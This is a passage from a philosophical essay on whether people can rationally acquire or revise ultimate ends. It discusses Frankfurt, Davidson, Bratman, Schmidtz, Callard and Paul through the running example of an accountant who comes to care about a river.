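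Piper's own proposal, which she left to a second volume, was that reason alone could give the self its structure. She argued that a divided self will always raise the question of which part is in charge, and that a self made up only of desires cannot end the regress. If she is right, reason must be able to assess ultimate ends, which Humeans deny.

### Deciding that the question is closed

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He joked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he also thought that they could stop without being arbitrary, because when someone identifies *decisively* with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no question about them. Watson found this unhelpful. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go any higher, then it is arbitrary. If it is more than that,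 then the commitment itself stops the regress, and since people can commit themselves directly to courses of action, higher-order desires become unnecessary or at least secondary. Piper objected that nobody can settle an unresolved question simply by being decisive about it.

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his earlier wording had been obscure and compared evaluating one's desires to checking a sum. Someone who has added up some figures could go on checking the result forever. But if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, stopping is not arbitrary. In the same way, a person can stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict or doubt and expects none. By deciding in favour of a desire at that point, she makes it fully her own. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) gives a critical account of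 this argument.

This is a good answer to the regress, because it shows that stopping can be reasonable even when a further step is possible. It also explains why most of us are not paralysed. It is a weaker answer to the charge of arbitrariness. When an accountant adds a column twice and gets the same total, the agreement is evidence that the total is right, because the column has a correct total whatever she thinks. But if she consults her desires twice and they agree, the second look can't confirm that the first was right unless there is something she ought to want. If there is, that is what justifies her end, and in deciding she only recognises it.

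The appeal to a decision creates another difficulty specific to the belief-desire model. Deciding is something the agent does, presumably for a reason. On Davidson's account, this reason includes a pro attitude, and we can ask whether *that* attitude is her own. Frankfurt could say that decisions of this kind are not actions with a further motive, but then they don't fit the model they were supposed to help.

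Deciding against a desire also doesn't get rid of it. Frankfurt described a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but also feels a spiteful wish to hurt him. Frankfurt held that if the man identifies with the first desire, the spite becomes external to him. Peeters asked whose desire it could be, if not his. He drew on David Velleman, who compared identification with repression in Freud's patient the "Rat Man". The patient acknowledged his love for his father but disowned his hatred of him, and Velleman thought that this disowning had made him ill. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas someone who rejects a desire in his sense may be well aware of it. The difference is real, but Velleman's warning still applies to people who mistake a flattering picture of themselves for the truth, as the accountant might if she denied that vanity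 has anything to do with her Saturdays.

### Being satisfied

Frankfurt tried again in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), where he explained identification partly by *satisfaction*. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no tendency to change how things stand with her. Satisfaction is a state of her whole mind and doesn't require an extra attitude of approval. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) calls Frankfurt's account of ownership the most influential one and puts the condition in terms of aversion. On this version, a desire is the agent's own if she wants it to lead her all the way to action and has no still higher-order aversion to wanting this.

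Satisfaction stops the regress because it requires only that a person have no inclination to change, and she can lack that inclination without having a higher-order desire. But too many people meet this condition. Someone may have no inclination to change because she is exhausted or depressed, or because her upbringing never let her imagine anything else. The citizens of *Brave New World* are also satisfied in this sense. Peeters thought the condition too weak for this kind of reason, and added that it fits poorly with Frankfurt's own view of a person as active in shaping her will.

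Frankfurt foresaw part of this. He required that the person's lack of any wish to change come from her appreciation of her own condition, which rules out at least some kinds of stupor. But if "appreciation" means only noticing her condition, the well-informed conformist still meets the requirement. If it means judging that her condition is good enough, then the account depends on an evaluation, and Watson was right that evaluation comes first.

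### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning underlies the engineers' belief-desire-intention programs, based an attitude's authority on its role in a person's life rather than its level in a hierarchy of desires. People adopt policies, such as never answering email at dinner, as well as particular plans. A *self-governing policy* concerns which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. The accountant might have a policy of giving weight to her concern for the river when she plans her weekends, and none to her wish to outdo the rowing club. She may still feel that wish, but she doesn't count it as a reason to do anything.

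Policies differ from passing desires in that they persist unless we have some reason to reconsider them, have to fit with our other plans, and connect what someone does this week with what she did last year and what she means to do next spring. Bratman argued that such attitudes have a claim to settle where the agent stands because they help unify her life over time. This is the best of the replies to the charge of arbitrariness. Watson had asked what gives a second-order volition any special relation to oneself, and Bratman can point to this unifying role, which passing desires of any order don't play.

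Bratman's appeal to self-governing policies is not a complete answer. A man may live for decades by a policy of treating every wish for rest as a sign of weakness, because his father did, and come to feel that the policy was never really his. Bratman required that a policy not conflict with the person's other self-governing policies, a condition he adapted from Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction. This rules out the man's policy once such a conflict arises, but not in the earlier years, when he organised everything around it and never questioned it. Perhaps we should say that the policy was his in those years, since Bratman's account is about self-government and people can govern themselves badly.

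### What endorsement adds to a new end

With Bratman's repairs, a hierarchy of desires can do much of what Frankfurt wanted. It can distinguish an agent's own ends from urges that merely occur in her. Suppose the accountant discovered how much she cared about the river only when the fish died. If she then welcomes this concern and starts giving it weight in her plans, it becomes her own in a way it wasn't on the day of the spill. But she has endorsed an end she already had, which is different from reasoning her way to a new one.

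Second-order volitions can't explain how someone adopts a new end, because nobody can want a desire to move her unless she already has it. Frankfurt allowed one possible exception, in which someone admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves that person. The accountant might feel this about the oldest of the regulars, but her admiration wouldn't yet give her his love of the river.

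In her third year, the accountant has a second-order desire of the simpler kind, like the doctor's. She wants to care about the river, and she believes that walking its length and learning its history might make her care. This desire and belief explain why she goes on the walks, just as her wish for company explained the first Saturday. Davidson, too, gave second-order desires a part in how people change their own values. If the walks succeed, the desire and belief also help explain what caused her new end, but they don't show what she came to see in the river.

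We can also ask why she wanted to care. Perhaps she thought her Saturdays would be more fun, in which case the desire to care was instrumental, and she would have no further use for it if the clean-ups stopped. Or perhaps she wanted to care for its own sake. Then she already had a new ultimate end, being someone who loves the river, and we still have to explain how she came to have that end. Frankfurt's later work put less weight on levels of desire. Frankfurt (2005) named reason and love as the sources of our decisive motivations and of the constraints on them. That describes the regulars more plausibly, but love is one of the things we were trying to explain.

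Desires about desires are even further from justifying an end. Frankfurt wrote in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and that there is no essential restriction on their basis. Suppose one of the volunteers has spent the same five years learning to hate the rowing club. He wants this hatred to move him, counts any inconvenience to the rowers as a point in favour of a plan, and has no inclination to change. His hatred is as much his own as the accountant's love of the river is hers. The two have arranged their desires in the same way, so if hers is the better end, the reason must lie in what rivers and rowing clubs are like.

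## What did Davidson say about changing one's own values?

The volunteer who hates the rowing club might one day dislike this about himself and try to change. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, discussed such efforts in the last two paragraphs of "Paradoxes of Irrationality", a 1982 essay. He concluded that when someone acts to change one of her desires, the cause of the change cannot be a reason for what it causes. If that is right, a belief and a desire can produce a new end without making it intelligible. But the essay is mostly about irrationality, and the conclusion depends on what he had already said about irrational people.

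### Causes that are not reasons

Davidson wanted to explain how people can fail by their own standards, not why they do things others consider foolish. Climbing Everest without oxygen may be reckless, but someone who has thought about the dangers and still wants to go isn't being inconsistent. The belief-desire model makes failure by one's own standards hard to explain, because explaining an intentional action means showing what made it reasonable from the agent's point of view. If we do this too well for an irrational action, it no longer looks irrational.

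Davidson's main example comes from one of Freud's case histories. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realises that it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and puts the branch where he found it. His desire to protect other walkers and his beliefs about where the branch is dangerous explain each action. If he also thinks that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, his desire and belief still explain why he went, but not why he went against his own judgement.

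Davidson rejected two traditional answers because he wanted to allow that the man knew what he was doing and did it on purpose. Socrates, as Plato reports him, held that nobody willingly does what he knows to be worse, so the man must have been ignorant of something. The other answer, which Davidson named after Medea, is that a passion can overwhelm the will, as when Medea begs her own hand not to murder her children. If so, the man would not have gone back intentionally.

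Davidson found the irrationality in how the man treats a principle he accepts, that one ought to do what one judges best, all things considered. When the man weighs up whether to go back, his wish to move the branch counts in favour, but the time and trouble count for more. The same wish is then his motive for ignoring the principle, but it isn't an objection to the principle itself.

This is the difference between a reason for *having* a principle and a reason *for the principle*. Suppose a firm will promote an accountant only if she believes in its principle for valuing stock. The promotion is a reason for her to have the principle, but a reason for the principle itself would be that it gives accurate figures.

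Davidson gave a simpler example of a young man who badly wants a well-shaped calf and therefore comes to believe he has one. The belief gives him pleasure, so he has a reason for wanting to hold it, but his pleasure is not evidence about his leg. Here, as in the park example, a mental state causes something without being a reason for it. Davidson thought desires and emotions could be irrational in the same way.

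### A mind with parts

It is puzzling how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. Describing the cause as an event in the brain leaves out the irrationality, because nothing conflicts under that description. But if we describe it as a belief or a desire, we expect it to be a reason for the state it causes, even though it isn't.

Davidson pointed out that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, and that this isn't puzzling when the two states belong to different people. In his example, he wants you to come into his garden, so he grows a beautiful flower there. You crave a look at the flower and come in. His wish caused your craving, but it wasn't your reason, and you may not have known about it. He suggested that parts of a single mind can affect each other in the same way. Within each part, beliefs and desires fit together better than they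 do in the person as a whole. He took the idea from Freud but kept only the outline. The parts need not be little people, they can overlap, and nothing in them has to be unconscious. The boundary between two parts falls where one mental state affects another without being a reason for it.

The philosopher John Heil thought this needlessly complicated. If a man insults Wayne against his better judgement, his desire to do so may simply have had more force than he thought it deserved. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replied that this explains how the man came to act against his judgement, but not how a single mind can accept the principle that we should follow our best judgement and also form an intention that contradicts it. Without a division, we would have to attribute an open contradiction to the man, and Davidson held that we would then have misinterpreted him. Amen is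 right that Heil did not solve Davidson's puzzle, though someone who finds it ordinary for people to accept a principle and break it may see little need for a solution.

### Acting to change a desire

A mental cause that is not a reason need not make anyone irrational. If humming a tune helps someone to remember a name, the tune is not a reason for thinking of the name, but nothing has gone wrong. Davidson was more interested in self-criticism, which we admire, and which some people have thought the essence of rationality and the source of freedom. Someone approves or disapproves of one of her own desires, as two of Frankfurt's addicts do, and then acts to change it. Davidson's argument about such cases is very short, but we can set it out like this:

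1. An agent judges one of her desires and acts to change it.
2. Her reasons for doing so come from values outside the content of the desire she is changing.
3. If she succeeds, these reasons cause the change.
4. A reason for bringing it about that one has an attitude is not a reason for the attitude itself.
5. So the cause of the change is not a reason for the desire that results.

Davidson did not state step 4 in these paragraphs, but he had already illustrated it with the well-turned calf, and the argument needs it.

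This argument applies to the accountant's walks along the river. Her wish to care about the river is a good reason for the walks, and may be what eventually makes her care. But since she might have had the same wish about the canal, it counts no more in favour of the river than the young man's wish counts in favour of his leg.

Davidson can accept all of this and keep the belief-desire model. In discussing Hume, Petersson argued that beliefs can change a person's passions directly, so long as they act merely as causes, and that the distinction between acting as a reason and acting merely as a cause is essential to the model. Davidson's argument allows desires about desires to act merely as causes too. The model can therefore explain a new end causally without rationalising it.

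Bayne (2003), in *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will*, objected that if something other than a reason causes a weak-willed person to act, the person has no control over it and so isn't free. Bayne didn't think this objection was necessarily fatal. It has even less force against self-improvement, since the accountant chose to go on the walks and hoped they would have this effect.

Davidson did not say why the young man is irrational and the accountant isn't. Presumably the young man accepts the rule that beliefs should follow the evidence but breaks it, while the accountant has no similar rule about desires. But this explanation works only if she can care about the river without thinking it worth caring about. If caring includes that thought, and she has talked herself into it because it would make her Saturdays more fun, she is in much the same position as the young man.

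The young man could instead take up cycling, look in the mirror a year later, and see a well-turned calf. His wish would have caused his belief, but only by leading him to create evidence for it, and that evidence would be a good reason for the belief. Similarly, the accountant might notice kingfishers and otter tracks for the first time on her walks, and come to care about the river because of them. Davidson would still be right that her original wish was not a reason for the new desire, but what she saw on her walks could be one.

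### Changing a desire by thinking about it

Davidson wrote about people who *act* to change their desires, but people also change what they want by thinking about it. Suppose the volunteer who hates the rowing club learns that the hatred is raising his blood pressure, and takes up breathing exercises to calm the hatred. His health gives him a reason to stop hating the club, but it doesn't show that the hatred was a mistake. He might instead remember that the rowers once pulled a child out of the water, and realise that his only complaint about them is their shouting. Because he values fairness and sees that the hatred is unfair, he then has a reason against the hatred itself.

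Both reasons come from values outside the hatred, but Davidson's conclusion is true only of the first. He infers too quickly that because the reasons come from elsewhere, they cannot be reasons for what they cause. Reasons for beliefs also come from elsewhere. The laboratory's figures are not part of the claim that sewage is getting into the river, yet they are a reason to believe it. Whether a consideration is a reason for wanting or hating something depends on whether it concerns that thing or only the advantages of wanting or hating it.

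Earlier in the essay, Davidson allowed that desires can have reasons of this kind. He wrote that most of our wishes, hopes, desires and fears depend on a simple, usually unnoticed inference from other attitudes. For example, we hope it will rain because we want the crops to prosper and believe that rain will help them. This shows that another of a person's attitudes can be a reason for a desire as well as its cause. It doesn't show that an *ultimate* end can have a reason, because the hope for rain is instrumental.

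Davidson might answer that the volunteer's sense of fairness and his hatred belong to different parts of his mind. But Davidson draws the boundary between two parts where one affects the other without giving a reason, so he can't use the boundary to prove that there is no reason. He also held that someone who weighs competing considerations and reaches a judgement must have brought them within the same part of his mind. The volunteer brings his sense of fairness and his hatred together in this way when he asks himself whether the rowers deserve to be hated.

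The accountant could likewise have either kind of reason. The prospect of more enjoyable Saturdays would be a reason to acquire the concern. The rare fish that spawns in the river would be a reason to care about the river itself, even if it moves her only because she has always cared about such things. Her thought about the fish could be part of a rationalising explanation of her new end, because it shows what she saw in the river. Davidson doesn't rule this out in his last two paragraphs, but he also doesn't explain how the thought could lead her to want the river clean for its own sake, and not just as a way of protecting rare fish.

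### Does wanting something include thinking it good?

Whether thoughts like these can be reasons for a desire depends partly on what a desire is, and readers of Davidson disagree about what he took desires to be. Robert Myers, in a book written with Claudine Verheggen, argued that Davidson accepted only half of the usual Humean theory: he agreed that beliefs alone cannot move us to act, but he did not think that a desire is merely a disposition to do whatever we believe will bring something about. Hurley (2020) accepted this much of Myers's reading in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*.

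Hurley and Myers disagree about what else a desire involves. As Hurley describes it, Myers's view is that a person's desires depend on her beliefs about what she has reason to do. Together, her desires aim at getting this right, though no single desire has this aim. Hurley thinks that, for Davidson, each desire consists partly in holding its object to be good, just as each belief consists partly in holding something to be true. He cites Davidson's remark that to want to eat something sweet is to hold that eating something sweet is desirable, and traces the idea to Anscombe.

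If Hurley is right, we can defend a desire by pointing to other things we hold to be good, and we can lose one when we find evidence that its object isn't good. The accountant's love of wild places could then support her concern for the river, much as one belief supports another. Myers thought Davidson was mistaken to say that our pro attitudes depend on one another in this way. He would presumably look for her reason in a belief about the river, such as the belief that it deserves her protection.

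The text supports Hurley's reading better, but Davidson was rather cautious. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) he said that the simplest view would identify wanting poverty to end with judging that its end would be desirable. He found it hard to see how the two could develop entirely independently, but he thought there was no simple and detailed connection between them. He also warned against treating desire as a special kind of belief. Hurley's reading is consistent with this warning, because Hurley takes the judgement in a desire to be a practical one about what is good to bring about, and not just another belief.

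On either reading, the accountant can have a reason for her new desire when she gets it by thinking about the river. Davidson's argument about self-criticism therefore applies only to people who manage their desires in some other way, and it can't be a general account of how values change. That sort of management also looks worse on Hurley's reading. If the walks led the accountant to care about the river without showing her anything good in it, her only reason to consider it good would be that she had wanted to.

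### The values we have to share

Davidson had more to say about which ends a person can have at all, because he thought we can't understand anyone without attributing many of our own values to them. Suppose someone wants to see into the next valley and can climb one of two mountains. One is easier but may not give him the view, and the other is harder but certainly will. If he climbs the easier one, he may think he has a good chance of the view, or he may not much mind missing it. We can't tell which from his choice alone. If we ask him, we also have to work out what his words mean, which depends on what he believes and wants.

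Davidson argued that we can solve this problem only if we assume that other people are mostly coherent, mostly right about their surroundings, and moved by much the same things as we are. He called this assumption "charity" or "rational accommodation", and he thought nobody could understand other people without it. We have to suppose, for instance, that they want warmth, love, security and success, and want to avoid pain. (He was correspondingly reluctant to say that a computer has an end just because its program represents one.)

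This limits the ultimate ends we can ascribe to anyone, and so limits how far a person's ends can change. The accountant can start caring about the river and stop caring about the choir, but if she seemed to lose every ordinary desire overnight, we could no longer say what she wanted. Someone who acquires a strange new end must still want many familiar things. But because the limit applies to her desires as a whole, it doesn't explain why she came to care about the river, when a person just as easy to understand might have cared about stamps.

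In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson went further and argued that value judgements are true or false in much the same way as factual ones. He didn't think this required values to be located anywhere, and he regarded the question of where they are as unintelligible. He argued that two people really disagree about whether an act was right only if they mean the same thing by "right". To mean the same thing, they must share criteria for using the word, and those criteria settle who is correct. So if people fully understood one another and had all their non-evaluative facts straight, we should expect them to agree on their basic values. If they still seem to differ, and neither ignorance nor confusion explains it, we have probably misinterpreted somebody.

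Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, accepted Davidson's theory of interpretation for the sake of argument, but thought it guaranteed agreement only on a few basic and almost formal values, such as consistency. He pointed out that the criteria for a value judgement may themselves be evaluative. For example, whether it is right to pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good, and the non-evaluative facts may not settle that. There may also be several reasonable ways to apply a concept to a new case, which Davidson accepted for very difficult or unusual cases.

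Competent speakers also argue about the criteria themselves. Lillehammer observed that communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice. If we say that they have different concepts of justice, then they aren't really disagreeing about what is just. But they would still have to decide which concept to live by, and the facts might not determine the answer.

Lillehammer doubted that charity rules out even the strangest ends. Anscombe had asked whether we can make sense of someone who wants a saucer of mud but sees nothing good about having it. Lillehammer replied that someone might well have such a desire, provided his other attitudes were coherent and he generally responded to the world as we do. This seems right, and it means Davidson's theory excludes very few ultimate ends when we consider them one at a time.

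The principle of charity therefore doesn't do much to justify the accountant's end. She and the secretary of the rowing club might agree about the fish, the sewage and the date of the regatta. They both want company and security, and they understand each other. But they disagree about the reeds, which she wants to leave for the kingfishers and he wants to cut back for the boats. They have enough in common to argue about it, but nothing in Davidson's theory shows that either of them must be wrong.

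## Can an agent have a reason to take on an end it does not yet have?

As a teenager, Kate has no idea what to do with her life, but she wants to do *something*. She eventually decides on medicine, trains as a surgeon, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz (2008) used her story in *Choosing Ends*, a revision of a 1994 paper, to argue that people can choose ultimate ends rationally. He claimed that ordinary means-end reasoning is enough to explain this, which is surprising because such reasoning seemed unable to make anyone want something for its own sake.

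### Wanting to have ends

Schmidtz began with someone who wakes up wanting to run two miles. He may want to run for its own sake, or as a means to being healthy. Or he may want some exercise, in which case running is more a way of getting exercise than a means to it. Schmidtz called this last kind a *constitutive end*.

Kate's wish to settle on a career is another kind of end. Schmidtz called it a *maieutic end*, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Finding a spouse or a subject to study at university can also be a maieutic end.

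Schmidtz argued that Kate's reason for *choosing* an end need not be her reason for *pursuing* it. He was replying to the objection that if Kate chose medicine in order to have a career, medicine is just a means to having one. He may have cultivated his own love of writing because it would help him get a job at a research university, but it would be odd to conclude that he must stop wanting to write when he retires.

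This is consistent with the earlier argument about means and ends. Kate decides to go to medical school through means-end reasoning, and she learns to love surgery afterwards. Schmidtz accepted that people often grow into such commitments by habit and can't acquire them by a simple act of will.

Kate can also lose her maieutic end and still love surgery. Once she has settled on a career, she can stop looking for one and still have all her reasons to operate. She may go on valuing having a career, just as Schmidtz values his parked car but only has to chase it if the brake fails on a hill. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, by contrast, she would have no reason to go on operating once she stopped caring about prestige.

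Schmidtz thought that these goals all belong to a more general one, finding something to live for. Nobody is ever quite finished with that goal, so perhaps Kate still does everything, including surgery, in order to have something to live for. He answered this objection by imagining that her husband dies. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, she should now go back to looking for someone, as she did before she met him. But she can't, because she loved him in particular.

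Schmidtz thought that even the wish for something to live for has a rationale. People who have something to live for are more likely to survive, so the instinct to survive gives them a reason to look for it. Once they find it, they have another reason to survive. Kate, for example, has to be alive to operate. Every end in this circle therefore has some rationale. The accountant's ends also form a circle, but he wants a clean river only for the sake of the group and the group only for the sake of the river. Kate's circle is better because she wants surgery for its own sake, and only her *choice* of surgery served another purpose. Many other absorbing pursuits could complete her circle just as well, however. Schmidtz wrote that his aim was to show how ultimate ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se".

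He did suggest how to compare possible ends, mainly by asking how much each would give a person to live for. Kate also plays jazz guitar, but her friends find it intolerable, so playing will never make her feel competent the way surgery does. A drug habit leaves a man less able to pursue anything else, and nobody can depend on him. Ending world hunger is more important than coaching children's football, but someone who finds it overwhelming may get more to live for from coaching. If none of this settles the matter, Kate should pick something and hope to grow into it, as a buyer who can't decide between two good cars should eventually buy one.

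Philosophers worry that picking an end in this way is a kind of "bootstrapping". As *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) explains, if merely intending an end gave us a reason to take the means, we could create reasons by an act of will to do things we otherwise had no reason to do. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) described a related argument that we have reason to take the means to our ends only if those ends are worth pursuing. Kate can probably answer this worry, because she needed some career and surgery is a good one. Someone who decided to devote her life to counting gravel would find it harder to answer, because her decision wouldn't make the gravel worth counting.

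### What ultimate ends are good for

Frankfurt discussed the familiar view that a means gets its value from the end it serves in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009, first published 1992). In his lecture *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), he argued that ends also get value from the activity they make possible. We want to achieve our ultimate ends, but it also matters to us to *have* some, because otherwise we would have nothing worthwhile to do and would be bored. Frankfurt took boredom to be a serious threat because it dulls our attention, makes us notice fewer differences between things, and in the extreme case ends consciousness altogether.

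Having an end can therefore matter in a different way from achieving it. In a footnote to the 1992 essay, which Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt imagined someone who could do a lot of good just by pressing a button. A life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one spent pursuing a smaller good that required complex and varied activity. Likewise, if the council mended the sewage outfall and the river stayed clean by itself, the accountant would get what she wanted but lose much of what she does on Saturdays.

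This may make devotion look selfish. Frankfurt answered by imagining a man who tells a woman that loving her is the only thing that makes his life worth living. If she believes him, she is unlikely to conclude that he is using her. He benefits from loving her only if he cares about her for her own sake. Similarly, if the accountant kept checking whether the river was giving her enough to live for, she wouldn't yet care about it for its own sake, as the regulars do.

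Frankfurt thought that we cannot use reason to decide which ultimate ends to adopt. He believed that love gives us these ends, and that we cannot love something just by deciding to, though we can sometimes arrange our lives to make love more likely. He also thought that a lover does not need a reason, and wrote in his later lectures that "Love is not a conclusion." Frankfurt loved his children before he knew much about their merits, and he thought they were precious to him because he loved them, not the other way round.

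Frankfurt supported this with an argument about importance. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so to know whether it is important we must already know whether the difference is. He thought we could stop this regress only by looking at what people actually care about. But someone could stop it elsewhere by holding that a child's pain is important in itself, whatever further difference it makes, just as a series of ends can stop at something we want for its own sake. Frankfurt's argument shows that judgements of importance can't all rest on further judgements of the same kind, and his opponents can accept that.

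He was more convincing when he said that a person must already care about something before she can ask what to care about. Schmidtz agreed, but added that she may later leave behind what she first cared about, as we outgrow childhood.

### Explaining the steps

Suppose the accountant's wish to care about the river, in her third year, was a maieutic end. Her children have left home, and she wants something to live for besides other people's tax returns. We can then explain the next two years like this:

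1. She enrols in an evening class on river insects. She wants something to care about, and she believes that people who study a river tend to get attached to it.
2. She practises identifying mayfly larvae at the kitchen table. She wants to keep up with the class, and she believes that practice will help.
3. She spends her Saturdays next to the oldest of the regulars. She wants to be as keen as he is, and she believes that keenness is catching.
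4. She comes to care about the river for its own sake.

Enrolling, practising and choosing her company are all actions, and the belief-desire model explains each well. But coming to care is not a further action with its own primary reason. As in Davidson's cases of self-criticism, the desires and beliefs behind those actions help to cause the new end without being reasons for it.

### Reasons to have an attitude

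In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will get the money before it is time to drink, so you don't have to drink to get it. The money is an excellent reason to have the intention, but once you have the money you will have no reason to drink, and you know this now. Kavka concluded that you probably can't form the intention.

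Davidson's accountant, who would be promoted for believing in a principle, had a reason of this sort. Derek Parfit called such reasons "state-given" and those that support an attitude's object "object-given". He thought state-given reasons are really reasons to want to have the attitude and to try to acquire it. If the billionaire offered the accountant a million dollars to love the canal by midnight, she would have a strong reason to try, but she couldn't come to love it in time. If she had five years, she might come to love it by taking the right evening classes.

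A maieutic end gives a reason of the same kind. It is a reason to have some end or other, and the accountant could have satisfied it by taking up the cello. The volunteer who hates the rowing club could satisfy it through his hatred, which gives him plenty to live for. Schmidtz might reply that hatred leaves a person with less to live for in the long run, partly because our pursuits feel important when other people depend on us. But suppose the volunteer becomes treasurer of a campaign to abolish the regatta. His end would then pass most of Schmidtz's tests, because he is good with money, the work is demanding, and forty members rely on him.

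Schmidtz's account survives the difficulty, because he only claimed that the *choice* of an ultimate end can be rational. But the account doesn't give a rationalising explanation of the end itself. He allowed that when an end grips someone, we can call it rational in a sense if acquiring it gave her something to live for, whether or not she ever thought about that. This might justify what happened to her, but it can't show what she saw in her new end.

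### Aspiration

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard tried to explain how someone can act for the sake of a value she doesn't yet properly appreciate. The book's reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine contrasted this with the usual picture, in which an agent deliberates by combining the attitudes she already has and working out what follows from them.

Callard distinguished valuing something from merely believing it valuable. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, she observed that most of us believe opera is valuable, but that someone who values it also tends to act and feel in certain ways about it. By this standard, the accountant in her third year believes the river is valuable but doesn't yet fully value it.

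The Philosophical Quarterly's review of *Aspiration* gives the example of Gina, a student wondering whether to take a course in music appreciation. She doesn't value classical music very much, but she has caught glimpses of its value and is dissatisfied with her own response to it. She hopes to get something from the course but doesn't know what, because if she knew, she would already value it.

Callard thought that Gina acts on a *proleptic reason*, one that anticipates a value she can't yet fully appreciate. The abstract of Callard's 2016 paper describes someone who is aware of a defect in her appreciation of a value and feels the need to improve. Her reason reflects both what appeals to her now, such as a lively teacher or a tune she likes, and what will move the person she is trying to become. Callard insisted that these are two sides of a single reason. If Gina cared only about the teacher,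 she wouldn't mind if he switched to teaching pottery, and if she could already respond to music as she hopes to, she wouldn't need the course.

Wolfson (2024) objected in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants seem to have no desire to do the things they do, only an intellectual respect for them. This is a fair complaint about someone who sits through symphonies purely out of duty, but most people who take up music already enjoy some of it. They may also be curious, and curiosity is an ordinary desire.

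### The desire to become someone else

A belief-desire theorist can therefore say that Gina already has the desire she needs. She wants to become someone who appreciates classical music and believes the course will help, so she enrols. People do set out to acquire new values, but it isn't obvious that we need a new kind of reason to explain why.

Callard's answer depends on why Gina wants to become that sort of person. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), a chapter of the book, adapts an argument of Galen Strawson's into a dilemma about whether new values are continuous with old ones. If Gina wants to love music because she has always wanted to be cultivated, she is only working out what her old values require, and has not really changed them. If her new value has nothing to do with her old ones, it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing.

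Callard explains Gina's present efforts by the person she is trying to become. Gina regards her present interest in music as an imperfect version of the appreciation she hopes to have, and she corrects it as she learns. She doesn't derive the value of music from things she already wants. If we describe her desire to become a music lover as a fixed goal that she already understands, we leave out the way she corrects her interest.

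But people often want things that they can describe only indirectly. Someone halfway through a detective story wants to know who did it, and the accountant may want to see *whatever it is that the regulars see* in the river. Davidson's notion of a pro attitude is broad enough to cover this desire. Together with her belief that the oldest regular can show her, the desire explains why she spends her Saturdays next to him. The belief-desire model can therefore explain what aspirants do without a special category of reasons.

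The cello would have satisfied the accountant's maieutic end of having something to live for, but she can satisfy her desire to see what the regulars see only by finding something of value in the river. If she finds it, perhaps in the kingfishers and otter tracks she notices on her walks, she also has a reason to care about the river itself. Callard therefore seems right that a person can have a reason to take on an end before she has it, and that this reason can concern the end's own value.

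### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that we cannot make some choices in the way we normally consider rational. She imagined a chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it recommends it, but you can't know what it is like until you become one, and by then you will want different things. She thought having a first child is similar, because it teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way and may also change what you care about most.

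We normally choose by imagining what each option would be like and asking how much we would value it. Paul thought that a prospective parent can't do this, because she can't imagine what it will be like to have her own child. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to go by the preferences she has now or those she would have later. For the accountant, too, the answer may depend on when we ask. In her third year, when she sees how miserable a spill makes the regulars, loving the river may not seem worth it. By the fifth year, she wouldn't give it up. Frankfurt also stressed that love makes us vulnerable, and that we need to be careful about what we love because we can't simply choose to stop.

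Paul suggested that people can make such a choice to find out what their new life and preferences would be like. This fits the belief-desire model easily. For example, a woman wants to know what it is like to be a parent, and she believes that having a child is the only way to find out. But her curiosity gives her a reason to make the choice without supporting the particular ends she will acquire, since she could be just as curious about life as a vampire.

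Callard thought Paul focused too much on the moment of decision. People who want children often spend years talking about it and looking after other people's, and by the time they decide, they have begun to care about some of the things parents care about. Similarly, the accountant didn't choose to love the river on any particular Saturday. Gradual change makes the next step easier to imagine, but she still faces the problem of which preferences to trust, because each step also changes the preferences by which she judges the one after it.

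The accountant's later approval of the change does not settle the matter, because the change itself may have produced that approval. Schmidtz described a chess grand master whose devotion to the game has slowly destroyed his ability to find anything else important. He is perfectly satisfied with his choice, but only because it has turned him into someone whom nothing else would satisfy. The accountant's satisfaction in her fifth year is better evidence, as long as she can still weigh the river against the choir.

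## Can reasoning revise ultimate ends?

If the clean-up moves to the morning of choir practice, the accountant has to choose between the river and the choir, and by now she wants both for their own sake. Asking which is the better means won't help, because she doesn't want either merely as a means. An instrumentalist might say that she can only find out which desire is stronger. Other philosophers think she can still reason about the choice. She could work out more exactly what she wants for the river, look for a more general aim that makes sense of both ends, or try each arrangement for a month and learn from the experience.

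### Making a vague end definite

A couple agree that they want a good holiday. They can't look for means yet, because they haven't settled what a good holiday would be, and so don't know whether to ring an airline or buy a tent. Over an evening they decide that a good holiday for them this year means walking somewhere new, without early starts. Now they can look up trains. The train is a means to the holiday, but the walking isn't, because the holiday will consist of it.

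Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *specification*. Kolnai (1962), in *Deliberation is of Ends*, rejected the view that we deliberate only about means. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, first published in 1975, used specification to interpret Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about what is "toward the end". Something can be toward an end because it causes it, as a cloak causes warmth, or because having it counts as achieving all or part of the end. Wiggins thought that, for Aristotle, specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem, so people can get it wrong.

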